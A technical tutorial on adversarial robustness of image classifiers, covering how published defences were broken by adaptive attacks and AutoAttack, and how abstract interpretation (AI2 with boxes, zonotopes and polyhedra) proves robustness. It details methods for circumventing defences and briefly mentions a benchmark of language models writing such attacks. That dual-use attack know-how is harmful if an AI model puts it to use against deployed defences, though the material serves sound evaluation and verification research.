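1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
3. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
4. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some images.
5. A larger region does not make attacks more successful.

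Other researchers began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had cautioned. The ten-input network in the previous section, for example, would pass the random-sampling check.

### Thirteen defences with better evaluations

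An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Hardly any defence papers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether this had made the results reliable. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them using techniques that were already well known.

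Six of their results on CIFAR-10 are below. The radius is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under new attacks | Main problem with the earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Followed gradients valid only in a tiny area |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Used a numerically unstable loss |
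| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Stopped after too few steps |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged failed attacks instead of gradients |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the defence's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Maximised a loss that could rise without causing an error |

The ensemble diversity defence combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers tested it with ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack without changing the network. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. They next used an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong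 answers. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it reduced accuracy to zero.

This defence was one of three among the thirteen that combined several networks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already reported that combining weak defences gave little more protection than using them separately. Error-correcting codes, another of the three, had an accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5 in its designers' tests. That could not have been the true robust accuracy, because at this ε an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the network must then give every image the same label. With ten classes of roughly equal size, that label can be right for only about a tenth of the images. The designers had taken the falling accuracy curve as evidence that their defence did not interfere with gradients, but the curve should have fallen much further.

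In k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive and make the loss change abruptly. The designers did this deliberately to make gradients useless to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every step of their attack. Under this attack, the defence performed far worse than adversarial training alone would have.

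Asymmetrical adversarial training was a harder case, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right." The defence trains a separate detector for each class and, in one version, picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But raising every detector's score by the same amount also raises that score, without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised each wrong class's score in turn, relative to the others.

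Tramèr et al. (2020) concluded that no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences they tested, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If so, someone has to study each defence to work out where it might fail, and even a careful evaluation can miss the weak point.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers can run on any defence without adjusting the test. They recommended it as a minimum requirement for new defences.

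The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The initial step is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole region. At set intervals, each attack halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss. It also halves the step size if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. This lets the search cover the region broadly at first and then concentrate on a promising part.

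One of these two attacks uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that does not change when a network inflates its scores. In its basic form, the loss is

−(s_L − s_r) / (s₁ − s₃),

where s_L is the correct class's score, s_r is the highest score among the wrong classes, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two classes score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The inflated scores of defensive distillation would therefore not stop this attack. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes, one at a time.

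The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with a limit of 5,000 trials per image. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example, even if the other three fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, the difference was 0.03 points. They also tested nine randomised networks, and accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven.

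A fixed set of attacks can still overestimate robustness. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 52.4% to 18.50%, while an adaptive attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to the defence left their adversarially trained version with 0.16%. The two teams may not have used the same trained network, but a gap this large supports using adaptive attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a way to assemble the combination of attacks automatically, though it draws on the same component attacks as AutoAttack.

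### What survived

Adversarial training held up much better. The most robust defences that Croce and Hein tested were all variations on it. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks they tested at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was at most 4.6 percentage points below the published figures.

Mądry and colleagues had also invited others to attack their networks. They released the MNIST network's weights in October 2017 and, according to the *MNIST challenge* page, accepted new attacks until May 2022. AutoAttack reduced accuracy from their lowest published figure of 89.3% to 88.50% on MNIST, and from 45.8% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracies differ slightly between the two papers, so the comparison may not be exact, and other attacks may have lowered the figures a little further since. Even so, these losses are small compared with the collapses described above.

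The MNIST result is also relevant to the conjecture that no gradient attack will do much better than PGD. Croce and Hein found that Square Attack alone reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56%, while none of their three gradient-based attacks reduced it below 90.57%. So even if the conjecture holds for a network, a different kind of search could still find errors that gradient attacks miss.

Progress since then is visible on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also records lower figures found by other attacks. Entries from 2020 and 2021 suggest where the gains on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 came from:

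- **More training images.** One method reached 56.17% using only the standard training images. With extra images it reached 60.04%, even on a network with fewer layers.
- **Larger networks.** Another method, also with extra images, rose from 62.76% on a 28-layer network to 65.87% on a wider one with 70 layers.
- **Synthetic images.** A 28-layer network reached 60.73% without any extra real images, by training on pictures from a generative model.

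More recently, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page, which collects benchmark results, listed 71.1% for a 2023 method. Its network had the same 70-layer design, so size alone cannot explain the rise from 65.87%. The page includes only three results, and the current record may be higher. At 71.1%, the network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attack, including those it gets wrong without any attack.

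Researchers are now also trying to automate the search for weaknesses. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write attacks that break published image defences, and measures how far each attack lowers a defence's accuracy. The paper describes the task as hard but within reach of current models. If language models become good at it, defenders will be able to run many more adaptive attacks before publishing a defence, and attackers will be able to do the same afterwards. The evidence for many defences of language models also comes from tests against known attacks, so it cannot guarantee robustness against new ones.

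A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when it is well suited to the defence. Ten steps of PGD gave little evidence about ensemble diversity, but years of varied attacks on Mądry's networks are good evidence that their true robust accuracy is not far below the measured figures. After Tramèr and colleagues attacked asymmetrical adversarial training, more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one further point, so they thought a much larger drop was unlikely. They acknowledged that without a certificate their evaluation "will ultimately always be empirical."

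For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison, a verifier had proved that the true robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack left the network with 93.96% accuracy. Mądry's networks have withstood many attacks, but no one has proved such a lower bound for them.

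## How can abstract interpretation prove something about infinitely many inputs?

Abstract interpretation covers a whole robustness region at once by computing with shapes instead of single inputs. A box, for example, contains infinitely many points, but a computer can store it as a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A verifier can start with a box that contains the region and calculate a shape that contains every output the network produces for inputs in the box. If every point in that shape has the correct label, the network is locally robust.

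### Origins in program analysis

Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, developed the theory for ordinary programs, to unify methods of analysis that had seemed unrelated. Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 10, computes y = 2x + 1 and divides 100 by y. An analyser that tracks intervals calculates that 2x lies in [0, 20] and y in [1, 21]. Because zero is outside [1, 21], these few multiplications and additions prove that the program never divides by zero for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

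An interval can also contain values that the variable never takes. If a program sets x to either 2 or 6, the analyser stores the interval [2, 6], which includes 4. When the program later divides by x − 4, the analyser reports a possible division by zero, which is a false alarm because x is never 4.

For programs in general, a sound tool that always finishes must fail to prove some correct programs correct. The reason is Rice's theorem, which Urban and Miné cite and which implies that no automatic tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Abstract interpretation has still been useful in industry. Astrée, an analyser that aircraft manufacturers use to check C code, combines over 40 abstract domains and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. Miné reports in a tutorial on the theory that the car and space industries also use such tools routinely.

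Image classifiers of the kind described here are simpler to analyse than many programs in one respect: they have no loops, so one pass through their layers is enough. When a program contains a loop, the analyser has to go through it repeatedly until the intervals stop growing, and it often has to enlarge them deliberately to make that happen. Rice's theorem does not rule out complete verification of ReLU networks, and complete verifiers for them exist, although they can be too slow.

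### The soundness condition

A layer f normally turns one vector x into another, f(x). The concrete transformer of f, written T_f, does the same for a whole set X and returns the set of all the results:

T_f(X) = { f(x) : x in X }.

Let N be the whole network, X the robustness region and C the set of score vectors in which the correct class has the highest score. The network is locally robust exactly when T_N(X) ⊆ C, meaning that every input in X produces an output in C. A verifier works with shapes from an abstract domain instead of computing T_N(X).

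The abstraction function α takes a set and returns a shape that encloses it, and the concretisation function γ takes a shape and returns the set of all points inside it. With intervals, α turns {2, 6} into [2, 6], and γ turns [2, 6] into the set of all numbers from 2 to 6. Applying α and then γ to a set X may add points but never removes any, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)).

The abstract transformer of f, written T#_f, takes a shape and returns another shape. It is sound if, for every shape a,

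T_f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T#_f(a)).

An abstract transformer is sound if applying the real layer to any point in the original shape always gives a point inside the new shape. For example, an abstract transformer can add two intervals by adding their lower ends and their upper ends, so [1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205]. This is sound because if l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, then l + l′ ≤ x + y ≤ u + u′. Soundness alone does not make a transformer useful, so the designer also wants the new shape to be as small as possible without taking too long to compute.

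### From one layer to a whole network

If the transformers for two successive layers f and g are sound, applying one after the other is sound too. The proof takes two lines:

T_g(T_f(γ(a))) ⊆ T_g(γ(T#_f(a)))

T_g(γ(T#_f(a))) ⊆ γ(T#_g(T#_f(a))).

The upper line holds because T#_f is sound and adding points to a set cannot remove any of g's results. The lower line is g's soundness condition applied to the shape T#_f(a). Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of layers.

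The final check is then

γ(T#_N(α(X))) ⊆ C.

If the check succeeds, the network classifies every input in the region X correctly. Each x in X lies in γ(α(X)), so N(x) lies in the final shape, which is inside C.

Because of this, a designer has to prove soundness only once for each type of layer, and the result applies to every network built from those types. Albarghouthi traces this approach to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, who verified a short factorial program by proving a lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas. Urban and Miné caution that people usually write soundness proofs on paper, so a proof can contain a mistake and the software can contain a bug. The developers of Verasco, another program analyser, reduced this risk with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, but this took a lot of effort.

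### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

Gehr and colleagues compare three abstract domains on a set of four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The set is small enough to check directly, so readers can see how much each domain's shape adds to it.

A box gives every coordinate its own interval:

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

The smallest box around the four points is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. It contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, five more than the original set. Boxes require the least computation of the three domains. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum over a box, the verifier picks the end of each interval that makes its term smallest and adds up the terms. For the upper bound, it picks the ends that make each term largest. If x is in [5, 10] and y is in [20, 30], then 3x − 2y is at least 15 − 60 = −45 and at most 30 − 40 = −10.

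A zonotope writes every coordinate as a central value plus a weighted sum of error terms:

xᵢ = cᵢ + Mᵢ₁e₁ + … + Mᵢₘeₘ, with each eⱼ between −1 and 1.

A zonotope represents values that vary together by letting coordinates share error terms. For example, (2 + e₁, 3 + e₁ + e₂) is a parallelogram centred on (2, 3). Varying e₁ alone moves the point along a diagonal from (1, 2) to (3, 4), and e₂ moves it up or down by up to 1. To find how far a coordinate can move from its centre, the verifier adds the absolute values of its error terms' weights. Here the vertical coordinate is 3 plus or minus 2, so it ranges from 1 to 5.

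Gehr and colleagues enclose the four points in the zonotope

(1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃).

It is a hexagon that leaves out two corners of the box, (0, 3) and (2, 1), and contains seven whole-number points. An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope without adding any points, since

W(c + Me) + b = (Wc + b) + (WM)e.

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b. It can be any convex shape with flat sides and does not have to be symmetric. For the four points, the inequalities are

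x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, x₂ ≤ 4 − x₁, x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ x₁.

They describe the quadrilateral with the four points as its corners. It contains only one other whole-number point, (1, 2).

The extra precision requires more computation. If the ℓ∞ ball around an MNIST image lies entirely within the permitted brightness range, writing it as a zonotope takes 784 error terms, one per pixel. Passing that zonotope through the affine part of a layer takes about as much computation as passing 785 single images through it, one for the centre and one for each error term. A box takes about as much as two images. ReLUs can add further error terms, so tools often limit the number, which saves time but makes the shapes looser.

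For polyhedra, even finding the range of one coordinate requires solving a linear program. Cousot and Halbwachs (1978) introduced the polyhedra domain for program analysis in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*. Venet, in *The Gauge Domain*, calls it elegant and precise, but says that convex hulls in many dimensions take too much computation for the domain to be practical on programs of realistic size. One difficulty is that a box in 784 dimensions has only 1,568 faces but 2^784 corners, about 10^236, so any method that has to list the corners is infeasible.

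All three domains can represent an ℓ∞ ball exactly, but they may only approximate other regions, which loses precision before the analysis of the network begins. For example, the images within a given straight-line distance of the original form a disc in two dimensions. A disc has a smallest enclosing box but no smallest enclosing zonotope or polyhedron, because another pair of faces can always cut off more of the excess. The analyst therefore has to decide how many faces to use.

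Albarghouthi also gives a language example, where the aim is to show that replacing words with synonyms does not change a classifier's answer. If each of 20 words has five possible versions, there are 5^20 sentences, or about 95 trillion. If a single number represents each word, 20 intervals, one per word, can enclose all the sentences. This box also contains many points that correspond to no sentence, so it is a good approximation only when synonyms have similar numbers.

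### The four points pass through a matrix

Gehr and colleagues apply the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 1) to the four points. The outputs are therefore

y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂.

The property to prove is y₁ ≥ −2. It is true, since the four points give y₁ the values −1, 1, −1 and 2.

With the box, the smallest possible y₁ is 2 × 0 − 3 = −3 and the largest is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The interval [−3, 3] includes values below −2, so the proof fails. With the zonotope,

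y₁ = 2(1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂) − (2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃) = 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃.

The sizes of the weights add up to 2, so y₁ lies in [−2, 2] and the proof succeeds.

| Set | Whole-number points before the matrix | Range of y₁ | Is y₁ ≥ −2 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four points | 4 | −1 to 2 | Yes, by checking each point |
| Box | 9 | −3 to 3 | No |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 to 2 | Yes |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 to 2 | Yes |

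The zonotope only just succeeds. It could not prove that y₁ ≥ −1.5, although this is also true, whereas the polyhedron could.

The box fails because it treats x₁ and x₂ as independent. y₁ can reach −3 only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, and although each value occurs among the four points, no point has both. In the zonotope, x₁ and x₂ share the term e₁, so they tend to rise and fall together. Part of the effect of e₁ on y₁ therefore cancels, leaving a weight of 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the two coordinates had separate error terms instead of e₁, the weights of those terms would be 1 and 0.5. The total for y₁ would then rise from 2 to 3, giving the same interval as the box, [−3, 3].

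Albarghouthi gives an even simpler case, a network that computes x + (−x), which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1], because it treats x and −x as independent. A zonotope gives exactly 0, because the error terms cancel.

### How the error grows with depth

In the four-point example, the error came entirely from putting a box around the points, since the interval [−3, 3] is the exact range of y₁ over that box. An ℓ∞ ball is already a box, so boxes give the exact range of every neuron's affine part in the first layer. The error starts in the second layer. First-layer neurons share the same pixels, so their outputs vary together, but a box around those outputs treats them as independent.

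The error can grow quickly. Take a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and a layer without ReLUs that rotates it by 45 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2).

The rotated square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. Another such layer rotates this larger box, and the next box has sides twice as long as the original square's. Eight layers make a full turn and return every point to where it began, but the box is now 16 times too wide in each direction. A zonotope begins as (e₁, e₂), becomes (−e₂, e₁) after two layers and returns to (e₁, e₂) after eight, with no error.

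Real networks are more complicated than rotations, but their layers also repeatedly add and subtract quantities that depend on the same pixels, which can make boxes accumulate error. Whether boxes are still precise enough depends on the weights, and in a deep network the error can easily exceed the margin that the verifier is trying to prove. Real networks also have ReLUs between their affine maps, which can introduce error even with zonotopes.

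The same problem can affect the final comparison between scores. Suppose the output shape for two classes is the zonotope (2 + e₁, 4 + e₁ + e₂), and the correct class is the one with the score 4 + e₁ + e₂. Taken separately, the scores lie in [1, 3] and [2, 6]. These intervals overlap, so they do not show which score is higher. Subtracting the scores as zonotopes gives

(4 + e₁ + e₂) − (2 + e₁) = 2 + e₂,

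which is always at least 1. The correct class therefore wins everywhere in the region, and the verifier has proved a lower bound of 1 on the margin.

### What a failed proof means

A successful check proves the property, however loose the shapes were, but a failed check usually leaves the question open. For the four points, the box gives [−3, 3] for y₁, which proves neither y₁ ≥ −2 nor y₁ ≥ 0. The first property is true, so its failure is a false alarm. The second is false, because (0, 1) and (1, 3) both give −1. An analyst who sees only the interval cannot determine which failure is the false alarm.

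The output shape can disprove a property only if it lies entirely outside C, which would mean that every input in the region violates the property. This cannot happen when the network labels the original image correctly, because that image is in the region and its output is in C.

After a failed check, the analyst can search for an adversarial example. This is easy in the four-point example, since the only point of the box with y₁ = −3 is (0, 3), which is not one of the four points. In a deep network, the part of the output shape that fails the check may not correspond to any input. The analyst can still attack the real network, but if the attack also fails, it remains unknown whether the network is robust.

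Another option is to repeat the analysis with a more precise domain. If the analysis fails with boxes but succeeds with zonotopes, robustness is still proved, because a single success by a sound analysis is enough.

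## How does AI2 carry a set of inputs through a network?

AI2 applies abstract interpretation to image classifiers, so it needs a sound abstract transformer for every type of layer they contain. Gehr and colleagues rewrote all the layers in one small language and designed transformers for its three constructions, rather than a separate transformer for each layer type.

### Conditional affine transformations

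Functions in this language are conditional affine transformations, or CAT functions. There are three ways to build one:

1. Any affine map, f(x) = Wx + b, is a CAT function.
2. A case distinction between CAT functions is a CAT function. It pairs each function fᵢ with a condition Eᵢ and returns fᵢ(x) for the first condition that x satisfies.
3. Applying one CAT function to the result of another gives a CAT function.

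A condition is a comparison of the form xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, xᵢ ≥ 0 or xᵢ < 0, or several of these joined by "and".

A ReLU on neuron i is a case distinction with two cases:

ReLUᵢ(x) = x if xᵢ ≥ 0, and Iᵢx if xᵢ < 0.

Iᵢ is the identity matrix with zeros in row i, so multiplying x by it sets xᵢ to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. For x = (3, −1), ReLU₁ returns (3, −1), and ReLU₂ then returns (3, 0). A fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input, is an affine map followed by one ReLU per neuron.

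Treating the neurons one at a time keeps the number of cases small. A layer with 50 ReLUs has 100 cases this way, instead of one for each of the 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations of active and inactive neurons. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey with code for many verifiers, describes a slightly different version of AI2, in which the verifier splits the shape by all the combinations in a layer at once and merges the results at the end.

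A convolutional layer becomes an affine map once the image is a single list of numbers. Gehr and colleagues use a 4 × 4 image whose top rows are (0, 4, 2, 1) and (−1, 0, 1, −2), with a 2 × 2 filter whose rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 2) and whose bias is 1. Over the top-left corner, the filter gives

1 × 0 + 0 × 4 + (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 0 + 1 = 2.

Reading the image row by row gives a list of 16 numbers, with the four pixels in that corner at positions 1, 2, 5 and 6. The first row of the matrix therefore has the weights 1, 0, −1 and 2 in those columns and zeros elsewhere. Sliding the filter one pixel to the right moves the weights to columns 2, 3, 6 and 7, which gives the next row. The filter fits in nine positions, so the matrix has nine rows and 16 columns. The layer then applies ReLUs, as a fully connected layer does.

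A max-pooling layer shrinks an image by dividing it into small blocks and keeping only the largest value in each. In CAT form, it starts with an affine map that reorders the pixels so that each block's values are next to each other. A case distinction then handles each block, with one case for each value that could be the largest. For a block of four values, the cases are:

- x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≥ x₃ and x₁ ≥ x₄: keep x₁
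- x₂ ≥ x₁, x₂ ≥ x₃ and x₂ ≥ x₄: keep x₂
- x₃ ≥ x₁, x₃ ≥ x₂ and x₃ ≥ x₄: keep x₃
- x₄ ≥ x₁, x₄ ≥ x₂ and x₄ ≥ x₃: keep x₄

If the block contains 0, 1, 2 and −4, the function keeps x₃ = 2 and deletes the other three values. Deleting entries from a list is also an affine map, whose matrix has a single 1 in each row. A 4 × 4 image has four such blocks, so the list shrinks from 16 numbers to 13, 10, 7 and finally 4.

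### The three transformer rules

The rule for case distinctions needs two operations on shapes. The meet of a shape a with a condition E, written a ⊓ E, is a shape that contains every point of a satisfying E. The join of two shapes, written a ⊔ b, is a shape that contains both of them. Either operation may add extra points, but neither may lose any:

γ(a) ∩ {x : x satisfies E} ⊆ γ(a ⊓ E)

γ(a) ∪ γ(b) ⊆ γ(a ⊔ b).

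The three rules are then:

- **Affine map.** Apply W and b to the shape. For zonotopes and polyhedra, this is exact.
- **Case distinction.** Meet the shape with each condition, transform each part with the function for that case, and join the results: T#_f(a) = T#_f₁(a ⊓ E₁) ⊔ … ⊔ T#_fₖ(a ⊓ Eₖ).
- **Composition.** Apply the transformers one after the other.

If no point in the shape satisfies a condition, the meet can return the empty shape, written ⊥. Joining ⊥ to another shape leaves that shape unchanged. A ReLU that is active or inactive throughout the shape adds no error, because one of its two cases is empty and the other is affine.

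Max pooling over two values illustrates the rule for case distinctions with boxes. Let x₁ lie in [0, 3] and x₂ in [2, 5]. If x₁ ≥ x₂, both values must lie in [2, 3], so the maximum, x₁, lies in [2, 3]. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the maximum is x₂, which can still take any value in [2, 5]. The join of these two boxes is [2, 5], which is the exact range of the maximum.

Theorem 1 of Gehr and colleagues is that the rules are sound for every CAT function f and every shape a:

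T_f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T#_f(a)).

The proof follows the structure of f. Affine transformers are sound by assumption, and the previous section showed that composing sound transformers preserves soundness. For a case distinction, take any point x in the shape a and let Eᵢ be the first condition it satisfies, so that the function returns fᵢ(x). This point lies in a ⊓ Eᵢ, because the meet keeps every point of a that satisfies Eᵢ. Its image fᵢ(x) lies in the transformed part, because the transformer for fᵢ is sound, and the join keeps that image in the final shape.

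This argument requires only that the abstract domain have a sound affine transformer, meet and join, so AI2 can run with any such domain. Gehr and colleagues connected AI2 to Apron, an existing library of these domains.

### The four points pass through a ReLU

The four-point example in the previous section stopped after the matrix. Call the two values at that stage h₁ and h₂. The zonotope was

h₁ = 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃

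h₂ = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃,

with every error term between −1 and 1. It is a hexagon with corners (−2, 2), (−1, 3), (1, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The four points themselves are now (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (2, 2). A ReLU on each coordinate completes the layer and produces the scores y₁ and y₂ for two classes. Gehr and colleagues set out to prove that all four inputs belong to class 2.

ReLU₁ takes four steps:

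1. **Meet with h₁ ≥ 0.** AI2 restricts e₂ to [0, 1] and keeps the formulas for h₁ and h₂. This is the active part.
2. **Meet with h₁ < 0.** AI2 restricts e₂ to [−1, 0] instead. This is the inactive part.
3. **Transform each part.** The active part stays as it is. In the inactive part h₁ becomes 0, which leaves (0, 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃), a vertical line from (0, 1) to (0, 3).
4. **Join.** The vertical line already lies inside the active part, so the join is just the active part.

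ReLU₂ changes nothing. Since h₂ ranges from 1 to 3, its inactive case is empty. The final shape is therefore

y₁ = 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃

y₂ = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃,

where e₁ and e₃ lie in [−1, 1] and e₂ lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the scores gives

y₂ − y₁ = 2 − e₂ + e₃ ≥ 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

Class 2 never scores lower than class 1 anywhere in the shape, so the property y₂ ≥ y₁ holds. The lower bound of zero on y₂ − y₁ is exact, because the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce ties. Gehr and colleagues let class 2 win ties here, but the definition of local robustness given at the start requires the correct class to score strictly higher, so both ties would count as failures under it. Adding 0.1 to class 2's score would break the ties in its favour and raise the bound to 0.1.

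The same shape cannot prove that y₁ ≥ 0, although a ReLU never returns a negative number, because it contains the point (−1, 2) when e₁ = −1, e₂ = 0 and e₃ = 1. The box from the previous section does prove that y₁ ≥ 0, since the ReLUs turn h₁ in [−3, 3] and h₂ in [1, 3] into y₁ in [0, 3] and y₂ in [1, 3]. But these intervals also allow y₁ to exceed y₂ by as much as 2.

| Domain | Range of y₁ | Lower bound on y₂ − y₁ | Is y₂ ≥ y₁ proved? | Is y₁ ≥ 0 proved? |
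|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 to 3 | −2 | No | Yes |
| Zonotope | −1 to 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Polyhedron | 0 to 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The polyhedron's final shape is the quadrilateral whose corners are the four real outputs, (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 3).

### Extra points from the meet

The negative values of y₁ come from the meet. Cutting the hexagon along h₁ = 0 leaves a pentagon on the right, with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 3). A pentagon is not centre-symmetric, so it is not a zonotope. The zonotope that AI2 uses for the active part also includes the triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 2). The active case leaves the triangle's points unchanged, although a real ReLU would set their negative first coordinates to zero.

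AI2 could have enclosed the pentagon in a different zonotope, such as the rectangle with h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [1, 3]. This rectangle would also prove that y₁ ≥ 0, but it includes the corner (2, 1), where class 1 has the higher score, so the proof for class 2 would fail. The rectangle and AI2's zonotope overlap only in the pentagon, which is not itself a zonotope. No zonotope containing the pentagon can therefore fit inside both, so there is no best choice. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) describes this as a known drawback of zonotopes, since an intersection need not be a zonotope and there may be no best zonotope around it.

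Ghorbal and colleagues narrow the intervals of the error terms, a method that Gehr and colleagues cite as one way to compute a meet. Ghorbal's example program reads x between 0 and 10 and computes y = x² − x. If y ≥ 0, the program replaces y with x/10, and otherwise with x² + 2. The final value of y always lies between 0 and 3.

The analyser writes x = 5 + 5e₁ and encloses x² − x in the form 32.5 + 45e₁ + 12.5e₂. In the branch where this is negative,

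45e₁ < −32.5 − 12.5e₂ ≤ −32.5 + 12.5 = −20,

so e₁ must be below −0.444 and x below 2.78. The true limit is 1, but 2.78 is much better than 10. Ghorbal and colleagues report that boxes, polyhedra and zonotopes without this narrowing all allowed final values of y up to 102 or more. With it, the upper limit fell to 9.73.

Narrowing the intervals in this way is always sound, but sometimes it has no effect. In the four-point example, h₁ ≥ 0 implies only that e₂ ≥ −1, which was already known. AI2's restriction to e₂ ≥ 0 needs a different justification, because e₂ can be negative when h₁ is positive. For example, (e₁, e₂, e₃) = (1, −0.5, −1) gives the point (0.5, 2). The restriction excludes these values but still allows (0, 0.5, 0), which gives the same point.

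The same replacement always works here. If h₁ ≥ 0 and e₂ is negative, set e₁ and e₃ to their average and set e₂ to h₁. Neither coordinate changes, so the active part loses no points, and a similar argument covers the inactive part. If a third neuron also depended on e₂, the replacement could change that neuron's value, and the restriction might then discard real points. An implementation for larger layers must therefore check all the coordinates or use a method that is sound in general, such as interval narrowing.

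### Extra points from the join

The join caused no loss in the four-point example, because one part contained the other. Usually it has to build a new zonotope around both, and there are several ways to do so. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) compares two of them on the zonotopes

(1 + 2e₁, −1 + e₁ − 2e₂) and (3 + e₁, 1 + 2e₁ − e₂).

One method averages the centres and the weights, then adds new error terms to cover the differences. The other keeps the smaller weight for each error term, or zero if the two weights have opposite signs, and adds one new error term per coordinate.

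| Shape | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both zonotopes, exactly | −1 to 4 | −4 to 4 | −5 to 1 |
| Join by averaging | −1 to 5 | −5 to 5 | −5 to 1 |
| Join by smaller weights | −1 to 4 | −4 to 4 | −6 to 3 |

The smaller-weights method gives the exact range of each coordinate but a loose range for their difference, while averaging does the reverse. If the coordinates were the scores of two classes, the label would depend on their difference, so averaging would be the better choice here. But averaging can produce many more error terms, which slow down every later layer.

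### Keeping several zonotopes

The simplest way to avoid a lossy join is to keep the zonotopes separate. AI2 can do this with a powerset domain, which represents a set of values as the union of a list of zonotopes. A join then just combines two lists. However, every unstable ReLU can double the length of the list, so ten of them could turn one zonotope into 1,024.

AI2 therefore limits the number of zonotopes to N, which makes this a bounded powerset domain. When there are more than N, AI2 finds the smallest axis-aligned box around each zonotope, picks the two zonotopes whose boxes have the closest centres, and replaces them with their join. It repeats this until at most N remain. For example, if N = 2 and three zonotopes have boxes centred at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (5, 5), AI2 merges the first two.

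This rule is a heuristic. Two long, thin zonotopes that cross in the middle can have the same centre, so AI2 would merge them early even if the result were much larger than either. A poor choice can make a proof fail, but any proof AI2 completes is still correct because every join contains both of the shapes it replaces.

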